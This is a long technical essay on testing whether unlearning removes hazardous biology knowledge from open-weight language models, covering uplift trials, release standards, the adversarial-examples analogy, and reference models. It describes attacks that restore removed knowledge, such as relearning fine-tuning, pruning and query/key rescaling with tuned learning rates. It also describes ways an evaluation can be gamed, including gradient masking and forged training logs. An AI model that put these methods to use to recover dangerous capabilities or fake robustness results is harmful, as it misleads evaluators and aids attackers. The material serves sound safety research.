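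The evidence that models add little is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but there were so few successes that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also caution against treating the result as a worst case, since better models and more practised users could do more. However, they supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

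The second trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), used biology tasks that people can do on a computer, and the models made a large difference. Novices with models got over 17% of answers right, against about 5% for those with only the internet. On a hard test of virology troubleshooting, the average scores were 0.277 with models and 0.051 with only the internet.

The trials' results probably differ because written problems depend on what a model can explain, while laboratory work also depends on manual skill and practice. The comparison with outside sources therefore depends heavily on the target. Forget tests such as WMDP-Bio measure written knowledge, for which the internet alone is a poor substitute for a model. When the target was a finished virus, a mid-2025 model didn't clearly beat the internet.

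The control group in the laboratory trial also had no AI at all, which is no longer a realistic alternative because an attacker in late 2026 can choose among many downloadable models. A developer needs to know what its own model adds to those, and a trial could measure this by giving a third group the best existing open model. The developer's model would presumably have a smaller advantage over the open model than over no AI.

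Such a trial would be slow and expensive for a company that releases models several times a year. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it the following February, and two newer models came out while it was still running. Benchmarks are the practical alternative, though they are crude. Some of their faults cancel out when two models are compared on the same benchmark, but a textbook can't be scored on one, so the effort needed to learn from a textbook remains largely a guess.

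### Finding the answer and understanding it

O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from biology abstracts and gave their models each question with the abstract that answered it. The models trained on filtered data did well, even though they had learned almost nothing about the subject from it. Circuit breaking prevented this when the abstracts were used alone, but no defence survived when they were combined with fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that where a search tool can supply the answer, the model probably gives little extra help, because a person could use the tool directly.

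This is plausible for their own test, since they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. It is less plausible when the source needs interpretation. In the computer-based trial, people without models could search the internet freely and still averaged 0.051 on virology troubleshooting. The widest gap, 0.778 to 0.167, was on a coding task for which participants received the standard paper on reverse genetics, so having the right paper wasn't enough for most people without a model to explain it. The researchers suspect that the paper caused the gap, because it turned the task from finding the literature into understanding it.

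A common objection to the outside comparison is that a public source provides the facts but not the tutoring. A textbook doesn't answer follow-up questions or work out why an experiment failed. An analyst who counts the textbook as a full substitute for the model sets C_out too low, so the model passes too easily.

A defender of the standard can reply that C_out is the cost of reaching an ability, so it already includes the months a novice would spend working through the textbook, and the mistake is in how C_out was measured. Other public models can also tutor, so the lowest-cost alternative is likely to be an existing open model used with public papers. Better unlearning also wouldn't remove the tutoring, because a model that has lost the facts can still explain a paper it is given, as the filtered models did with the abstracts. If tutoring is the danger, the developer has to worry about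 the model's general skill as well as its knowledge of biology.

### A baseline that moves

Each released model becomes one of the alternatives that developers compare the next one with. Critics argue that a long series of releases could therefore become very dangerous, because each developer can justify its release by pointing to the previous one. Wallace and colleagues give this warning about their own method, so they recommend considering absolute risk alongside marginal risk.

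With a strict standard and perfect measurement, releasing models that pass C(θ) ≥ C_out can't lower C_out, because recovering the knowledge from any of them costs at least as much as getting it elsewhere. C_out can drift down when the standard allows some tolerance. Suppose developers accept a recovery cost of 90% of the current C_out as close enough, and each release uses the full allowance. After ten releases, the attacker's cost has fallen to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its starting value.

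Some tolerance is hard to avoid. Several scores in the gpt-oss study have margins of error a few points wide, and OpenAI's question was whether the release would *significantly* advance the frontier. A lead of three to five points over the best rival may be acceptable once, but ten such steps in a row would add 30 to 50 points.

A single careless release can also suddenly lower the baseline for everyone. If one developer ignores the standard and publishes a model whose removed knowledge anyone can recover for $50, C_out drops permanently to $50, and every developer can then pass with a recovery cost of $50.

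Defenders of the relative standard answer that this reflects the real situation after a careless release. Making the next model harder to restore wouldn't undo that release, and the blame belongs to the developer who made the knowledge easier to get. This seems right when one release makes it noticeably easier. It works badly when twenty releases each make it easier by an amount too small to measure, because then no developer is responsible for the total.

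One fix is to compare every new model with what the public could do on a fixed date, such as the start of 2025. Small steps would then add up and eventually fail the test. But the comparison would no longer measure the effect of the developer's current decision, which was the original reason for comparing with alternatives. The baseline would become an absolute standard, though one based on measurement instead of a guess.

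The other fix is to require both tests, as OpenAI did. The fixed threshold limits the gradual rise in risk across releases, and the comparison catches a model that stays under the threshold but still gives attackers something new. Requiring both doesn't settle what to do with a model that crosses the threshold when equally dangerous ones are already public. OpenAI didn't have to decide, because it judged that gpt-oss passed both tests. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review the cumulative trend across releases, and their rule on suspending release in the red zone includes no exception for abilities that are already available.

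## Where the analogy with adversarial examples holds and where it fails

All of these standards depend on finding the successful attack that takes the least effort. Researchers have studied a similar problem, adversarial examples in image classifiers, for more than a decade, and unlearning research has adopted much of that work, including some of its defences. The criterion for calling a defence robust is harder to adopt, because it assumes a limit on what the attacker may change, and no similar limit applies to someone who has downloaded a model.

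### The rule for image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. To create one from an image, an attacker calculates gradients as in training, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels in the direction that raises the model's error. Each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 255 in each of three colours, and a common rule lets the attacker change each value by at most 8, written 8/255.

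Let f(x) be the classifier's answer for a picture x with the right label y. The picture survives if

f(x + δ) = y for every δ that moves no value by more than 8/255

and *robust accuracy* is the share of test pictures that survive. Nobody can try every δ, so researchers run the strongest attacks they know and count the pictures that none of them breaks. The usual test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks.

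Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, explain why adversarial examples are limited to small changes. A small enough change shouldn't alter what a picture shows, so the right answer stays the same and any new answer is a mistake. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, and "dog" would then be correct.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found well over fifty papers that limited attackers to small changes, and objected that this limit didn't match any real attacker. They looked for a product whose attacker would need a change that nobody could notice, and found no convincing case. For example, someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. The limit is also a poor guide to what people notice, since shifting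 a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but usually counts as a large change.

Carlini and colleagues accept that the rule is narrow but defend it because it is precise enough to measure progress, and because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks. Passing is therefore necessary for security but not sufficient.

Progress has still been slow. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust of 98 models on CIFAR-10 classifies 75.28% of images correctly under AutoAttack. Without an attack, it classifies 93.6% correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

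Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that language models have made problems in adversarial machine learning harder to define, solve and evaluate. Their examples include unlearning and *un-finetunable* models, which are supposed to withstand fine-tuning. Nicholas Carlini, one of the four authors, also led the 2019 guide.

### No limit on weight changes does the same job

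The usual defence for image classifiers is *adversarial training*, which trains the model on pictures that an attack has just altered. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, adapted this to unlearning by imagining an attacker who shifts the weights by δ:

minimise over θ: [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ; forget set) ] + λ · ℓ_r(θ; retain set)

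Here ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift, ρ is a small limit on it, and the rest is the ordinary unlearning objective. The worst shift is approximately a step of length ρ along the gradient of ℓ_f, so calculating it takes little compute. The method moves the model towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights don't bring the knowledge back.

One version of this, NPO-SAM, did little better than plain NPO in the February 2026 comparison of earlier defences. Its largest lead was 17 steps, but the NPO runs at that learning rate varied by about 25 steps, so the gain is hard to distinguish from chance.

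The limit ρ is useful in training, but it doesn't restrict a real attacker. Someone attacking an image classifier can also exceed 8/255, but a large enough change turns the picture into a picture of something else, so the new answer is no longer a mistake. Rando and colleagues point out that whether "dog" is wrong depends on the picture, whereas instructions for a weapon are unwanted whatever the input. The same reasoning applies when the attacker changes the weights, since the instructions are just as dangerous however large the change.

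Distance between weights is also a poor measure of how differently two models behave. In a language model, some weights produce numbers called queries and others produce keys, and the model uses only the products of the two. Rosati and colleagues multiplied the query weights by α and divided the key weights by it, which can move the weights a long way without changing any output. The distance that unlearning moves the weights can also mislead. According to *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), a large change may mostly affect weights that the model needs for other tasks, while a small one may affect the weights that matter for the forgotten material.

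### Letting the attacker retrain the model

Rando and colleagues point out that attacking an image classifier would be trivial if the attacker could fine-tune it, because the attacker could train it to have low accuracy. Tests of unlearning on open-weight models do allow the attacker to fine-tune.

The difference comes from who uses the model. An attack on a spam filter targets the company that runs it, and retraining a private copy doesn't change the company's copy. An attacker who wants weapons knowledge from an unlearned model uses the model themselves, so a private copy is all they need.

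People build un-finetunable models because a model that lacks the knowledge for a dangerous task couldn't help with it, whatever the prompt. Rando and colleagues reply that this defence faces a strictly stronger attacker than the image defences did. The attacker can choose any input and also alter the model, and attacks that combine the two have already broken several proposed defences.

Un-finetunable models are also harder to test than image defences. Testing an image defence mainly means checking that following the gradient over the pixels leads to adversarial examples. For an un-finetunable model, the tester has to do this over the weights, which Rando and colleagues say are often a thousand times as numerous. The gap can be far larger, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and Llama-3.1-8B has eight billion weights. The tester also has more settings to choose, and a mistake in any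 of them can weaken the attack.

Rando and colleagues call the threat models in unlearning overly strong. The complaint is fair for research, since nobody can compare defences that all fail. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the powers these threat models assume, so a test that leaves them out would be easier to interpret and less relevant to the model's release.

### The attacker may not need a working model

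An attacker seeking hazardous information doesn't have to preserve the model's other abilities, like French or arithmetic. Rando and colleagues note that this allows cruder attacks, such as *pruning*, which deletes some of the weights.

This affects how to score an attack that damages the model. The experiments on the SpecDef lock counted an attack as a failure once the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had doubled. In the relearning tests this was mostly reasonable, because when every run collapsed in this way the models also scored around chance on WMDP-Bio. The harmful fine-tuning tests were different. With a weak version of the lock (α = 1,000) and the lowest learning rate, at least one of the three runs in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* counted as collapsed. Yet the average harmfulness was 0.674, with a spread of only 0.044, so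 the collapsed run almost certainly passed the attack's target of 0.6 too. An attacker who only wanted harmful answers would have been satisfied. (The group doesn't claim that α = 1,000 is enough.)

Other attackers need a model with general skill, for example to plan months of laboratory work. A test for these attackers can reasonably require the attack to preserve that skill, but a test for someone who wants one protocol shouldn't require this. In either case the defender has to keep the model useful, and *Distance Is Not Enough* doesn't count a model as meaningfully robust if unlearning has ruined its general ability.

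### The attacker can bring the knowledge along

When an altered picture fools a classifier, the classifier has clearly made a mistake. With a language model, the attacker may have supplied the harmful content. Rando and colleagues give the example of a prompt that includes a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The output is harmful, but it contains nothing the attacker didn't already have. They conclude that there is no clear rule for deciding which attacks should count.

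Fine-tuning on hazardous papers is a subtler version of the same trick, because even a model that had never seen the subject would learn some of it from the papers. The attack can still help the attacker, because the model may be able to explain the papers or connect them to other things it knows. But the score alone doesn't show how much of the knowledge survived unlearning and how much came from the attacker's text. Experimenters can partly separate the two by keeping the tested facts out of that text.

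The effort of finding the papers matters most when an unlearned model is compared with one that was never trained on the material. A fixed threshold can ignore that effort, but the comparison has to count it on both sides, because an attacker who needs the papers for fine-tuning could also just read them.

### From failure rates to costs

Perfect robustness to small changes in a picture is a coherent goal, though it isn't quite reachable when each pixel can change by up to 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers of many sizes and projected that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. Reaching human performance by scaling alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. In a small study, they estimated that people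 also level off near 90%, because about a tenth of the attacked pictures no longer fit their labels. A smaller limit, or a rule that discards such pictures, would make 100% a sensible target.

No such repair works for unlimited retraining. A finite amount of retraining can restore the unlearned capability in any open-weight model, so the failure rate against an unlimited attacker is always 100%.

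Image researchers had met a simple version of this problem. If the attacker can change the pixels without limit, every attack should succeed, because any picture can become a plain grey square. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise testers to report how large a change the attack needs instead of how often it succeeds. For one picture this is

d(x) = min { size of δ : f(x + δ) ≠ y }

which has the same form as the recovery cost C(θ), the price of the cheapest attack that works.

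But d(x) measures how far the altered picture is from the original, while C(θ) measures the attacker's effort. The image rule deliberately puts no limit on that effort. Carlini and colleagues ask testers to imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary, and they say that few realistic attackers could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. Some attacks have needed a million. A 500-step bar for unlearning is the kind of limit Carlini and colleagues advise against. Unlearning researchers have no comparable limit on the attack's result, so they have to limit effort somehow, but the advice is a good reason to count money and expertise before steps.

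### Lessons that carry over

Most advice on running attacks applies whether the attacker changes pixels or weights. Carlini and colleagues insist on *adaptive* attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. Existing attacks at their default settings aren't enough, because they were tuned against older defences. Testers also shouldn't rely on the attack used in training, since the defence may have learned to resist only that one. This is a particular risk for methods like TAR, which train against simulated fine-tuning.

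A failed attack is evidence only about that attack. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 image defences that later tests found to be weaker than their inventors had reported. They also describe a warning sign called *hardness inversion*, in which a defence seems to do better against a stronger attacker. Similarly, extra relearning steps sometimes make an attack less successful, so a tester should report the attack's best result within the budget, not its last.

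Hiding gradients, which image researchers call *gradient masking*, makes a model look more robust than it is. The defence makes the gradient useless as a guide, so attacks that follow it fail, but the adversarial examples still exist and another kind of attack can find them.

Rosati and colleagues produced something very similar in a language model. They took the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, which had learned from the hazardous biology papers, and divided its query weights by 24 and multiplied its key weights by 24, which left its outputs unchanged. The median number of fine-tuning steps needed to reach 60% on the training questions rose from 125 to 225, compared with 150 for the filtered model as released. After 293 steps, the rescaled unfiltered model scored 42.7% on held-out questions, down from 60.0%. A tester with only these figures might conclude that the knowledge had been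 removed, but an attacker who knew about the change could reverse it in a single pass over the query and key weights.

For images, Carlini and colleagues suggest checking whether gradient-free attacks do better than gradient-based ones, which would probably mean the defence is masking its gradients. A similar check would make sense for unlearning, because the attacks by Kuo and colleagues broke fine-tuning defences without any training. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) relays the broader conclusion that existing unlearning is no more robust than ordinary safety fine-tuning, since both mostly hide the knowledge.

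Carlini and colleagues also ask attackers to keep to the conditions that a defence states. An attack outside those conditions can reveal something important, but it doesn't refute the defence's claim. The 3,375-step training run in *A Few Steps Further* therefore couldn't by itself refute a claim to resist 500 steps. By contrast, Qi and colleagues tested what TAR had claimed when they changed the random seed and a few other settings.

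### The case for tackling the harder problem

Rando and colleagues also give an argument against their own view. Progress may look slow because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. Researchers could have set an artificial limit on attacks against language models, such as a fixed length, but mostly chose to face attackers without limits. This argument is strong for open-weight models, whose attackers are unlimited in this sense, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether one defence is better than another.

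Some researchers think part of the task is easier for language models than for image classifiers, because a classifier has to answer "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat, whereas a chatbot should never give instructions for explosives. Removing a subject entirely is harder than it sounds, because attackers can break a harmful request into harmless-looking questions and developers usually want to keep neighbouring subjects, such as ordinary virology.

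Others argue that several imperfect safeguards together may reduce the risk enough. Rando and colleagues agree that layered systems have protected users, but worry that their complexity and secrecy keep outsiders from testing them properly. Layering also helps little with an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads it can leave out every safeguard that isn't in the weights.

Rando and colleagues accept that the most optimistic reply, that newer models are already harder to attack, may be true of typical attacks, but they see hardly any improvement against the worst ones. The February 2026 comparison of ten defences supports them on unlearning. At its two highest learning rates, no method applied after training lasted more than 70 steps on average.

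### Whether a relative standard is a narrow enough problem

Rando and colleagues see two good reasons to study attacks, and ask researchers to state which one applies. One is to expose a real danger, which can be valuable even if the study's target is vague. The other is to advance the science, and studies with this aim should work on a narrow, formal problem that can serve the purpose the pixel limit served for images. They argue that if researchers can't make progress on such problems, there is little hope of progress on the broader ones. A second position paper, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), makes nearly the same request. It attributes part of the difficulty to mixing two questions, whether an answer is harmful and whether a defence is robust.

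Gilmer and colleagues add that a useful problem must not be trivial, so no practical attack or defence should always succeed. A contest with unlimited retraining fails this condition. A fixed standard meets it if it specifies the budget, the permitted attacks and the target score. But the 8/255 limit on pixel changes has some basis in the images, since people can still recognise most of them after such changes, while nothing about a language model makes 500 retraining steps a natural limit.

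Comparison with a reference model that was never trained on the data comes closer to replacing the pixel limit, because the reference model's result under the same attack serves as the right answer. The small experiments by Siddiqui and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues seem to be the kind of problem that Rando and colleagues want, with clearly defined material to forget and a reference model that takes little compute to train. Frontier models are a harder case, partly because it is unclear which documents count as hazardous data.

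A classifier that fails within the 8/255 pixel limit will almost certainly fail in the real world. An unlearned model, however, might take half as much effort to attack as a model never trained on the subject and still take more than any attacker would put in, if the subject is hard enough to teach. Comparing the two models therefore tests for residual knowledge, and failing the comparison doesn't prove that the unlearned model is dangerous.

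The outside comparison makes a poor formal problem because its answer changes whenever another company releases a model, and it belongs instead in the study of real dangers. It resembles the example of the knocked-over stop sign, since both depend on whether an attacker would bother with a clever method when an easier one is available.

Researchers working on narrow problems may also be tempted to satisfy the measure without achieving its purpose. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studied classifiers of handwritten digits trained to ignore small pixel changes. Some had become so insensitive that an attacker could turn one digit into another without changing the classifier's answer. These changes could reduce true accuracy to the level of random guessing.

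The never-trained comparison has a similar loophole. The rescaled unfiltered model took 1.5 times as many steps as the filtered one. Unless the permitted attacks included rescaling, it would pass with any ρ up to 1.5, even though nobody had removed anything from it.

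## Whether the never-trained model gives a stable benchmark

The standard C(θ) ≥ ρ · C(θ_ref) treats the recovery cost of the never-trained model as a single number. But that number depends on which documents the developer leaves out, random variation in the training run, and which of many equivalent sets of weights the tester attacks. For a frontier model, training the reference is too expensive, so the number also depends on what is used in its place. Each of these problems has at least a partial answer.

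### Where the hazardous material ends

It is clear what it means to train a model without one patient's medical record, because the record is a file. Bioweapons knowledge is not confined to a definite set of documents, so it is less clear what to leave out. Rando and colleagues point out that a model can learn much of the plot of Harry Potter from Wikipedia pages and reviews without being trained on the books.

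Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, object that retraining removes only the documents somebody has identified, not what the model can work out from the rest. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because those pictures include people's own photographs of him. On safety, they note that a high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules. Removing all high-school chemistry would be absurd, so any line between hazardous and harmless text involves trade-offs that they call "difficult, if not arbitrary".

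The passing threshold depends on how hazardous text is defined. Suppose a reference trained under a narrow definition takes 2,000 steps to reach the target score, and one trained under a broad definition takes 6,000. With ρ = 0.9, an unlearned model that takes 3,000 steps passes the first comparison, which requires 1,800, and fails the second, which requires 5,400. A narrow definition normally lowers the threshold, so a developer who chooses the definition has a reason to choose a narrow one.

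The best reply is to define the reference by a published rule instead of by a topic. The keyword filter of O'Brien and colleagues is such a rule, and anyone with the data can run it again. Their work also gives a hint of how much it matters where the line is drawn, because they used two filters that differ in the final phase of pretraining, where the strong one removed 9.36% of the documents and the weak one 4.96%. Before any attack, the two models' scores on the biology tests were within about two and a half points of each other, and neither was consistently ahead. This is mildly reassuring, although both filters treated the first 500 billion tokens identically and differed only on the last 50 billion.

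A keyword rule can also fit the test too closely. O'Brien and colleagues extracted their key terms from the same collection of papers they later used as attack text. The filtered model may therefore perform worse on topics those papers cover than on other hazardous biology.

The chemistry example is a weaker objection to the never-trained benchmark than it seems. If a model can derive a toxic molecule from school chemistry, the never-trained model can too, and the benchmark should reflect that, because no unlearning method that spares chemistry could be expected to remove the ability. The ability may still be dangerous, but an absolute standard is the way to test for that.

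### Training runs that end in different places

Even after the documents are chosen, two training runs on the same data produce different weights, and Bogen and colleagues note that the resulting models can give significantly different outputs for the same prompt.

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, argue that matching a retrained model is an ill-posed goal for one class of methods. Developers now train models in stages, for example on general text, then instructions, then safety. Two models that go through the same stages in different orders end up with different weights. The question is whether unlearning makes them converge.

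Consider *gradient ascent*, which runs training backwards on the forget set. Take a single weight w and a forgotten fact that w should equal y, with loss (w − y)². Each step of ascent adds 2η(w − y) to w, where η is the learning rate. If two models have weights w₁ and w₂, then after one step the gap between them is

(1 + 2η) · (w₁ − w₂)

With η = 0.05, the gap grows by 10% at every step, so a gap of 0.01 becomes 1.17 after 50 steps. Yu and colleagues prove a general version for linear models with more weights than training examples. The two models' predictions diverge exponentially, so after enough steps at most one of them can be close to the retrained model.

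They then fine-tuned five language models with 1 to 14 billion weights in four stages: instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last. Yu and colleagues then made every model unlearn its refusals, using three methods that use only the forget set. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the refusal stage had come last. The order also affected the loss of mathematical skill, by 20 percentage points or more in some cases.

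In a separate experiment, they taught a model two wordings of each unsafe answer and had it unlearn one. The other wording survived under four of six training orders and also faded under the remaining two. So whether a method removes an idea or only one wording of it can depend on the training order, which the person running the method may not know.

These results don't cover most of the methods used on hazardous knowledge, because CUT and its relatives also use a retain set, and Yu and colleagues exclude such methods from their claim. The experiments also removed refusals rather than facts. More importantly, they concern whether an unlearned model behaves like the retrained one, and the relative standard requires less. Two unlearned models can differ on mathematics and still both take at least as long to recover as the reference.

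Training order can affect recovery time directly, though. Rosati and colleagues give an example of a model with one weight, which starts at 0. One hazardous example pulls the weight towards a secret value Y, which is +1 or −1, and harmless examples pull it back towards 0. With a training learning rate of 0.9, the weight ends at 0.9Y if the hazardous example comes last, and at 0.09Y if one harmless example follows it. Either way the sign of the weight reveals Y, so both models contain the same information. But an attacker using a learning rate of 0.1 needs 7 steps to get within 0.05 of Y in the first case and 28 in the second.

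They found a similar pattern in Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million weights. They moved a fixed block of training on one task to different points in a longer stream of ordinary text and measured how long the model took to recover the task. The model tended to recover faster when the block came later. The effect was strong for sorting news articles by topic and weaker for generating text. Material learned late therefore seems both harder to unlearn and easier to bring back, although the two findings come from different experiments. A reference "trained in the same way" should at least keep the remaining stages in the same order.

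### Proving that a model never saw the data

The phrase "never trained" is also a problem because training with and without a data point can lead to practically the same weights, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows. Each training step uses the average gradient over a small batch of examples, and a quite different batch can have almost the same average. A dishonest developer could therefore leave the weights unchanged, replace every batch in the training log that contains the unwanted data point with a clean batch that has a matching gradient, and present the log as proof that the model never saw that point.

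Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure, so an auditor has to inspect how the developer made the model. They worked with individual data points, but forging a training log that omits thousands of related papers would presumably be much harder.

The paradox is also less troubling for weapons knowledge than for privacy. If the weights are the ones that clean data would have produced, an attacker gains nothing from the model having once seen the papers. How quickly the weights relearn matters more than whether the model counts as "never trained." Auditing matters more for the reference model, because when a developer reports that its reference recovers in 300 steps, outsiders have to trust that the developer trained it honestly and didn't pick the fastest learner out of several.

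Another response is to drop the retrained model. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) describes definitions based on retraining as "generally not auditable" and replaces the reference with a test of statistical independence. A theorem shows that a model that passes the test and stays useful also satisfies an approximate form of the old guarantee. This is attractive for privacy because an outsider can run the test. It is much less useful for open-weight models because the criterion concerns the model's outputs. The two distilled students that Lee and colleagues trained had nearly identical outputs but relearned at very different speeds.

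The remaining option is to use several never-trained models as the reference. A tester trains them without the data to be unlearned, using a different random seed for each, then attacks each one and reports the spread of results. This is statistically sound, but it multiplies the training, which already takes more compute than any other part of the test.

### A guarantee over many runs and a single released model

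The formal (ε, δ) guarantee covers probabilities over many training runs, but a developer releases one model, not a distribution of them.

In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) examined what this guarantee implies for adversarial examples. On average over runs, it applies to anything computed from the model, including adversarial examples, but it can weaken for particular models. They prove that with probability 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)), the chances of finding a given set of adversarial examples differ between the unlearned and the retrained model by a factor of at least e^(2ε), instead of the intended limit of about e^ε. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, this happens about 2% of the time, and the difference is then at least 22% instead of at most about 11%.

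A second theorem uses geometry. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even a region with a small volume has a large boundary, so a slight change can easily move a picture into a region where the two models disagree. The theorem assumes that the pictures lie on a sphere and that the models agree on at most half of it. Hsu and colleagues consider the second assumption easy to meet when there are more than two classes. It still seems a lot to assume about two models that are supposed to be nearly indistinguishable, though most points on the sphere look like noise rather than pictures.

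The experiments don't depend on that assumption. Hsu and colleagues had image classifiers forget half the pictures in one class, then made small random changes to the forgotten pictures. They divided how often the unlearned model still gave the right label by how often a retrained model did. A ratio above 1 suggests a leftover trace. They call this residual knowledge, though the term can also mean any information left in the weights. On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of the forgotten pictures left such a trace when the changes were small.

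The same experiments show that average agreement with the retrained model can be misleading. NegGrad+ differed from that model by only 2.71 points on average across four accuracy measures, almost the smallest gap of any method. Yet it relearned the forgotten pictures in a single pass through the data, far faster than the retrained model.

Hsu and colleagues also propose a defence that trains the model not to recognise altered versions of the forgotten pictures. It can lower the ratio to 1 or below, but it can't target exactly 1 because that would require the retrained model. They tested only image classifiers and left text for others to study. For a language model, the natural counterpart of an altered picture is a reworded question, so a forget test should probably include paraphrases and put the same ones to the reference model.

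### Equivalent weights that learn at different speeds

The number of steps the never-trained model needs to learn the removed material also depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights the tester attacks. In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues proved that a guarantee based on information alone cannot exceed the number of steps needed by the fastest-learning of these sets.

The theorem doesn't imply that every set of weights is fast, so a guarantee could still be strong if all the equivalent versions of a filtered model are slow. Rosati and colleagues describe their result as a limit on certifying robustness by information alone, "not on the usefulness of unlearning or filtering".

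Suppose an attacker multiplies every query weight by 8 and divides every key weight by 8, which leaves the outputs unchanged. If w is an original query weight and w′ = 8w is the new one, the gradient with respect to w′ is an eighth of the gradient with respect to w. A training step therefore moves w′ an eighth as far as it would have moved w. Since w = w′/8, the step changes w by only 1/64 as much as before. By the same reasoning, each step moves the key weights 64 times as far, measured on their original scale.

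For plain gradient descent, then, rescaling is the same as leaving the weights alone and using a learning rate 64 times smaller for queries and 64 times larger for keys. An attacker doesn't have to rescale anything, just choose separate learning rates. (Other optimisers behave differently, and the exact equivalence fails for them.)

Rosati and colleagues tested a small news classifier built on top of a frozen language model. They erased the information completely and multiplied one matrix by a factor s. At s = 1 the classifier typically recovered after one step, and at s = 0.02 after about 306 steps. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 1/s², here 2,500, would restore the original speed exactly. A tester who used only one learning rate would have wrongly judged the second model to be robust.

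One reply is that the recovery cost C(θ) is already a minimum over attacks. If the permitted attacks include rescaling, which adds almost nothing to that cost, then two models that differ only by rescaling have practically the same C(θ). The benchmark is then stable again in principle, but testers have to search widely enough for the attack with the lowest cost. They could also use an attack whose progress doesn't depend on how the model is parameterized, such as *natural gradient* descent, which measures each step by how much it changes the model's predictions. Rosati and colleagues leave such attacks as an open question.

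### Re-reading the Deep Ignorance result

Rosati and colleagues compared rescaled versions of the *Deep Ignorance* models by training each version on 1,172 WMDP-Bio questions, in a single pass of 293 steps. They kept 100 other questions for testing and repeated every run with three orderings of the training questions. The table gives the median number of steps until accuracy on the training questions first reached 60%, and the average final accuracy.

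| Model | Change to query weights | Steps to 60% | Training questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | none | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | divided by 24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | none | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | multiplied by 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rosati and colleagues first call the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues reported "simply artifacts of the parameterization", and only later restrict the conclusion to "these runs and budget". The evidence supports the narrower claim.

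The held-out questions are the better measure of recovered knowledge, since the model never trained on them. On these questions, the filtered model was 14.7 points behind before rescaling and 6 points behind after, so rescaling removed about 60% of the gap. The remaining 6 points amount to six questions, and the three runs of the rescaled model had a standard deviation of 5 points, so the true gap could be close to zero or about twice as large.

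The attack also ran for only 293 steps on exam questions, far fewer than the 10,000 steps behind the original claim, so the gap could widen or vanish in a longer attack. The February comparison of defences gives Rosati and colleagues some support, since the filtered model fell quickly there without any rescaling. But much the same group ran that test, and it was also short.

The most important missing experiment is a comparison of the filtered and unfiltered models, each with the rescaling that makes it recover fastest. If rescaling also speeds up the unfiltered model, the gap between them may reopen. Rosati and colleagues swept several scalings on Pythia-14M, a much smaller model, and recovery took anywhere from 865 to 1,825 steps even though the scalings left the model's outputs unchanged. A similar sweep on both models would take modest work, since one run on the large models used a single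 processor.

Rescaling changes how quickly a model learns what the attacker provides, but it can't supply missing facts. The October results don't affect the finding that ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged.

The paper shows that a tester can't judge how much effort recovery takes in a never-trained model from the weights as released, though it doesn't show that filtering is useless. The filtered model's held-out score rose by 8.7 points after a change that took almost no compute, so a pass mark based on the original score would have overstated the reference model's robustness and been too strict for any model compared with it.

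### Substitutes for a reference nobody will train

Rando and colleagues write that a single training run can cost millions of dollars, and they list the cost of baseline models as one reason unlearning is hard to evaluate. Even O'Brien and colleagues, whose models are far smaller than frontier ones, stopped training them when the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP-Bio.

A developer could instead train a small replica of its model twice, with and without the hazardous material, and apply the ratio of recovery effort to the large model. This assumes the ratio doesn't change with size, but it might, because a larger model may infer more of the missing subject from related ones. Training replicas at three or four sizes would at least show whether the ratio tends to change with size.

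A randomly initialized student distilled from an unlearned model could also serve as the reference. But if the teacher's outputs still reveal knowledge that was meant to be removed, the student learns it too. The reference then relearns too quickly, which makes the test easier to pass. Judging an unlearning method by a reference made with the same method is also somewhat circular.

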